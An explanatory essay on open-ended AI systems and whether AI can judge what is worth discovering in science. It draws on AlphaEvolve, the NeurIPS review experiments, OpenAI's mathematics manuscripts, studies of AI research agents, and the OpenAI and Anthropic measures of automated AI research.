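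No observer can watch forever, so Hughes and colleagues also describe systems as open-ended over a limited period. One example is AdA, an AI agent that learned a wide range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

They also count AlphaGo as open-ended, because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that people could learn from. Yet AlphaGo had a fixed formal objective, to win at Go. It played against itself, so its opponents improved along with it, and winning kept requiring something new. A search with a fixed target can therefore still produce new results, although AlphaGo's discoveries were all about Go.

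### Language models as breeders

Language models may be able to recognise what people find interesting, since they have learned from so much human work. In *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 choose the images instead of human users, and measured how widely each collection spread across the space of possible pictures. The default version scored 0.614, almost the same as random selection (0.612) and lower than the human collection (0.681). With 1,000 agents, the score rose to 0.665, and the images depicted about as wide a range of subjects as those in the human collection.

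A wide spread of pictures did not guarantee that people would find them interesting. The 1,000 agents produced many finely detailed patterns that were hard to recognise as anything. In another run, the images that Gemini rated highest all showed lids of drinks cans. Gemini also bred a skull. Changing single connections in the skull's network was less destructive than in a gradient-trained network, but did not control separate features as neatly as in the human-bred one.

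Evolving programs is easier to automate when a computer can test the results. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. A database keeps a varied set of good programs as starting points, using ideas from MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. A computer can verify the new method algebraically.

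AlphaEvolve can explore many unfamiliar kinds of program, but it depends on an automatic evaluator to determine which ones are better. Its developers say its main limitation is that it works only on problems for which someone can build one. People had also chosen the matrix problem for it and decided that a method with fewer multiplications was worth finding.

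## Scientific research: deciding what is worth discovering

A scientist has to choose a question, find an answer, check it and judge how much it matters, often going back and forth between these steps. AlphaEvolve's matrix problem had a score for finding and checking an answer. But no score ranks that question against the others a mathematician could have worked on, and the importance of saving one multiplication depends on what people later do with the method.

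Outside mathematics, checking can be hard too. A team that thinks a drug slows dementia may need a trial lasting several years, and the trial's memory test is only a proxy for what patients and their families care about. Researchers also have no equivalent of the level number that goes up when DiG-bench players make a good choice. Novelty can't serve as a score, because a trivial project, such as counting the grains of sand on one beach, would also produce a new result.

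### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called the aim of guiding scientific progress towards social benefits "impossible and nonsensical" in "The Republic of Science" (1962). He compared science to a large jigsaw puzzle that a group wants to finish quickly. If each member takes home a share of the pieces, the group will get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any share fit together. If one person directs every move, the group can do no more than that person can think of. The group does best when its members work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible.

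Scientists decide what is worth discovering through publication. Nobody can judge more than a small part of science, but Polanyi thought that each scientist can judge work in neighbouring fields, and that these overlaps keep standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine. He judged a contribution by its plausibility, its originality and its scientific value, which included accuracy, importance to the rest of science and the interest of the subject. These criteria conflict, because referees who insist on plausibility keep out a lot of nonsense but may also reject original work that would have changed their views.

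When asked on a BBC radio programme in January 1945, neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, published 40 years earlier. That summer, the first atomic bombs released energy in accordance with Einstein's equation E = mc². If two well-informed people couldn't foresee this use a few months ahead, an official in 1905 could hardly have chosen to fund relativity because of it.

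Yet the United States built the atomic bomb through one of the most centrally directed projects in history. By then physicists had discovered nuclear fission, and the government knew what it wanted. Polanyi's argument is strongest before that stage, when nobody can describe the target. He objects to a single ranking of projects fixed in advance, whether a ministry or a program applies it, and not to machines as such. AI systems that read one another's results and chose their own next steps would fit his puzzle analogy quite well.

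### How chemists changed the question

In the same year, the historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that researchers in a field usually share a theory and a stock of solved problems, from which they learn what a good solution looks like. When they adopt a new theory, they may also change their minds about which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. They thought a metal was its ore plus phlogiston, which explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. But it was hard to explain why metals gain weight when they burn if they are losing phlogiston. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning metals combine with a gas from the air, which he later named oxygen. His theory explained the weight gain but not why metals are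 alike, and chemists stopped expecting a theory to explain that. A committee at the time that scored theories by how well they answered the accepted questions would have counted this failure against Lavoisier.

In a later essay, Kuhn denied that scientists choose theories arbitrarily and listed five qualities they generally want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new discoveries. Two scientists can want all five and still disagree because they give them different weights. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out in 2011 that choosing a theory this way resembles a council combining its residents' rankings. If each quality produces its own ranking of the theories, Arrow's theorem applies, and no rule for combining the rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions. Scientists can avoid this result by using more than rankings, such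 as the size of each theory's errors, but they must then decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory.

### Two committees for the same papers

Scientists in one field at one time might still agree well enough for their judgement to serve as a score. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested this in 2014. Its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of its papers. If both had drawn lots at that rate, they would have disagreed on

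2 × 0.225 × 0.775 ≈ 35%.

The two committees' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore about (0.74 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.26, almost the same as for the experts who judged whether short stories were coherent. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about 57%.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if new committees had reviewed the papers.

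Cortes and Lawrence later attributed half of the variation in the 2014 NeurIPS review scores to reviewers' subjective opinions. Among accepted papers, scores did not correlate with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the committees were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are also a proxy for quality, since a paper with a useful dataset can collect thousands without containing an important idea.

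A noisy score is easy to exploit by trying repeatedly. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one accepted, and can then announce only that one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem about claims that AI-written papers have passed peer review. In a 2025 case where the number of submissions is known, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

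### What the 722 mathematics manuscripts establish

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, so mathematicians don't have to rely on committees to do it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

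Many of the proofs also have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. That is about 156 results if each of the 372 families has one main result.

Mistakes in the reasoning of those proofs are very unlikely, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement in Lean means what it should. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 minus 3 is 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard theorem into an easy one that looks much the same. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or worth knowing.

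Readers have to check the proofs without a Lean version themselves, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The total of 722 is therefore a poor measure of how many new theorems mathematicians have gained.

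People still chose the questions and judged the results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI chose which results it considered significant enough to publish. In September, OpenAI had claimed a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had put that problem on a list of seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute now says someone has "apparently" solved it, but experts must still examine the proof.

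A correct answer may also be less valuable than the ideas used to reach it. Few mathematicians doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Mathematicians valued his proof because it connected two distant areas of mathematics. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an Australian mathematician writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI had solved, but could not understand the paper. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

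An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the proofs. It has also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports. Clearer explanations could remove part of the difficulty, and a machine's proof can still lead to further research. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that others have already built on its model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, which it released in May.

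### Research ideas before and after the work

In most sciences, researchers have to judge an idea before they can know whether it will work. In a 2024 study of such judgements, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers in language technology write project proposals and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write others on the same topics. A panel of 79 researchers then scored the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' averaged 4.84, although the panel rated the AI's slightly less feasible.

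The panel's judgments were not very reliable. Si and colleagues used half of its scores to predict which ideas would rank best or worst in the other half, and were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

In a second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

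So the proposals' scores predicted the projects' results poorly, and they favoured the AI. An idea may sound original because people in the field can see why it would fail and so haven't tried it. The model is now very old, and 43 projects are too few to rank human and AI ideas precisely. But the experiment is a good reason to distrust any comparison based only on proposals.

### Two projects with no score

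Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They used the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One project was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data no longer resembled its training data. For each project, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and rented processors for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

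They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people fixed only one bug in the surrounding software. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

The agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and gave them up within hours when an early test failed. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent on the table project ran out of ideas for a detector and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. One of the original authors called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. Both agents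 left more than half of their money for model calls unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. The AI reviewers might therefore be useful for training better agents, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest. But because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

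The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases might have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but they can't easily explain the artificial data or the unspent money. A repeat of the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, though that agent found a realistic dataset. The larger uncertainty is that there were only two projects and stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

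Agents have done much better on research that can be scored. In one project at Anthropic, they had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and each method was scored by how much of the resulting performance loss it recovered. Claude agents recovered 97%, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week, according to gentic.news. Agents have also improved quickly at reproducing published results from the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems scored about 20% on one such benchmark in 2024 and nearly 100% 15 months later. In both cases, people had already decided what to find out and what would count as success.

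### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured success by having an AI classifier review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

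OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six kinds: deciding what to do, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, but this is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence. OpenAI is more informative when it states directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

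If people keep those tasks, they limit how much agents can speed up the whole process. Suppose agents take over a share s of the work and do it k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

times as fast. If agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast, research speeds up about 3.6 times. Even if they did their 80% instantly, it would speed up only five times.

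Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

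Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Staff surveys also have problems. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had used one as evidence of how much its models could do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

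Such a percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a team spends 49 hours fixing code and one hour deciding which of two projects to drop. If the measure weights tasks by time, the decision counts as 2% of the work, even if the coding would have been worthless without it.

METR later examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of help from AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a range of 1.3 to 3 times and warns that AI might fully automate its own improvement within a year if the trend continues. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that work on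 "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, might not have sped up as much.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Outsiders can't fully check METR's report because Anthropic redacted parts of it, including some of the findings about risk. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, had already criticised how public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

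### Could a machine learn what matters?

The agents' poor judgement might be a lasting limit, or they might just not have learned good judgement yet. Human scientists have to learn it too, and Polanyi thought that they pick up much of it by working beside experienced researchers, who could not write it down as rules. A learning system might pick it up from the enormous number of examples in journals.

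In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model on pairs of AI research ideas from published papers to predict which idea in each pair had done better in experiments. On ideas about language technology, their system was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for 25 human experts. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing, so the training had taught the system something about which ideas work.

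AI models have also been tested on smaller choices within a project. When Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with the human researcher's, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. A startup called Inherent trained a small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent. Inherent removed results from published papers and rewarded Faraday for designing experiments that filled the gaps. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 469*, sees early signs of scientific taste in this, because Faraday has to decide what to investigate and when a result is good enough. But human researchers had already decided that the missing results were worth having.

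All three tests concern questions that a researcher can settle fairly soon, such as whether a method works. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied failed partly on such questions, for example whether a dataset was large enough to test an idea. More training could plausibly fix those failures.

It is much harder to learn whether an answer will matter, because the evidence may come decades later and the record contains mistakes. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored it until 1900. A model trained in 1890 on biologists' citations would probably have ignored it too. Training a model to agree with reviewers would not help much, since two NeurIPS committees agree so little on which papers are best. Using citations as the reward would train the model to write whatever researchers like to cite, and Kuhn's history suggests that their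 standards might change.

Human scientists also have difficulty judging importance, so this difficulty doesn't show that they will always do it better than machines. Biologists in 1890, for example, were ignoring Mendel's work. A machine could also follow thousands of neglected questions at once, which no person can do, and keep those that produce valuable results. It would need a way to recognise which results are valuable, but for a new theory or technique, later use provides part of the answer.

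Accurate predictions would not settle some choices about what to research. A government with money for one project might have to choose between a cheaper malaria drug and a telescope that could detect signs of life on distant planets. Even if a model could predict exactly what each project would discover and how many lives the drug would save, astronomers, patients and taxpayers could still disagree about which to fund.
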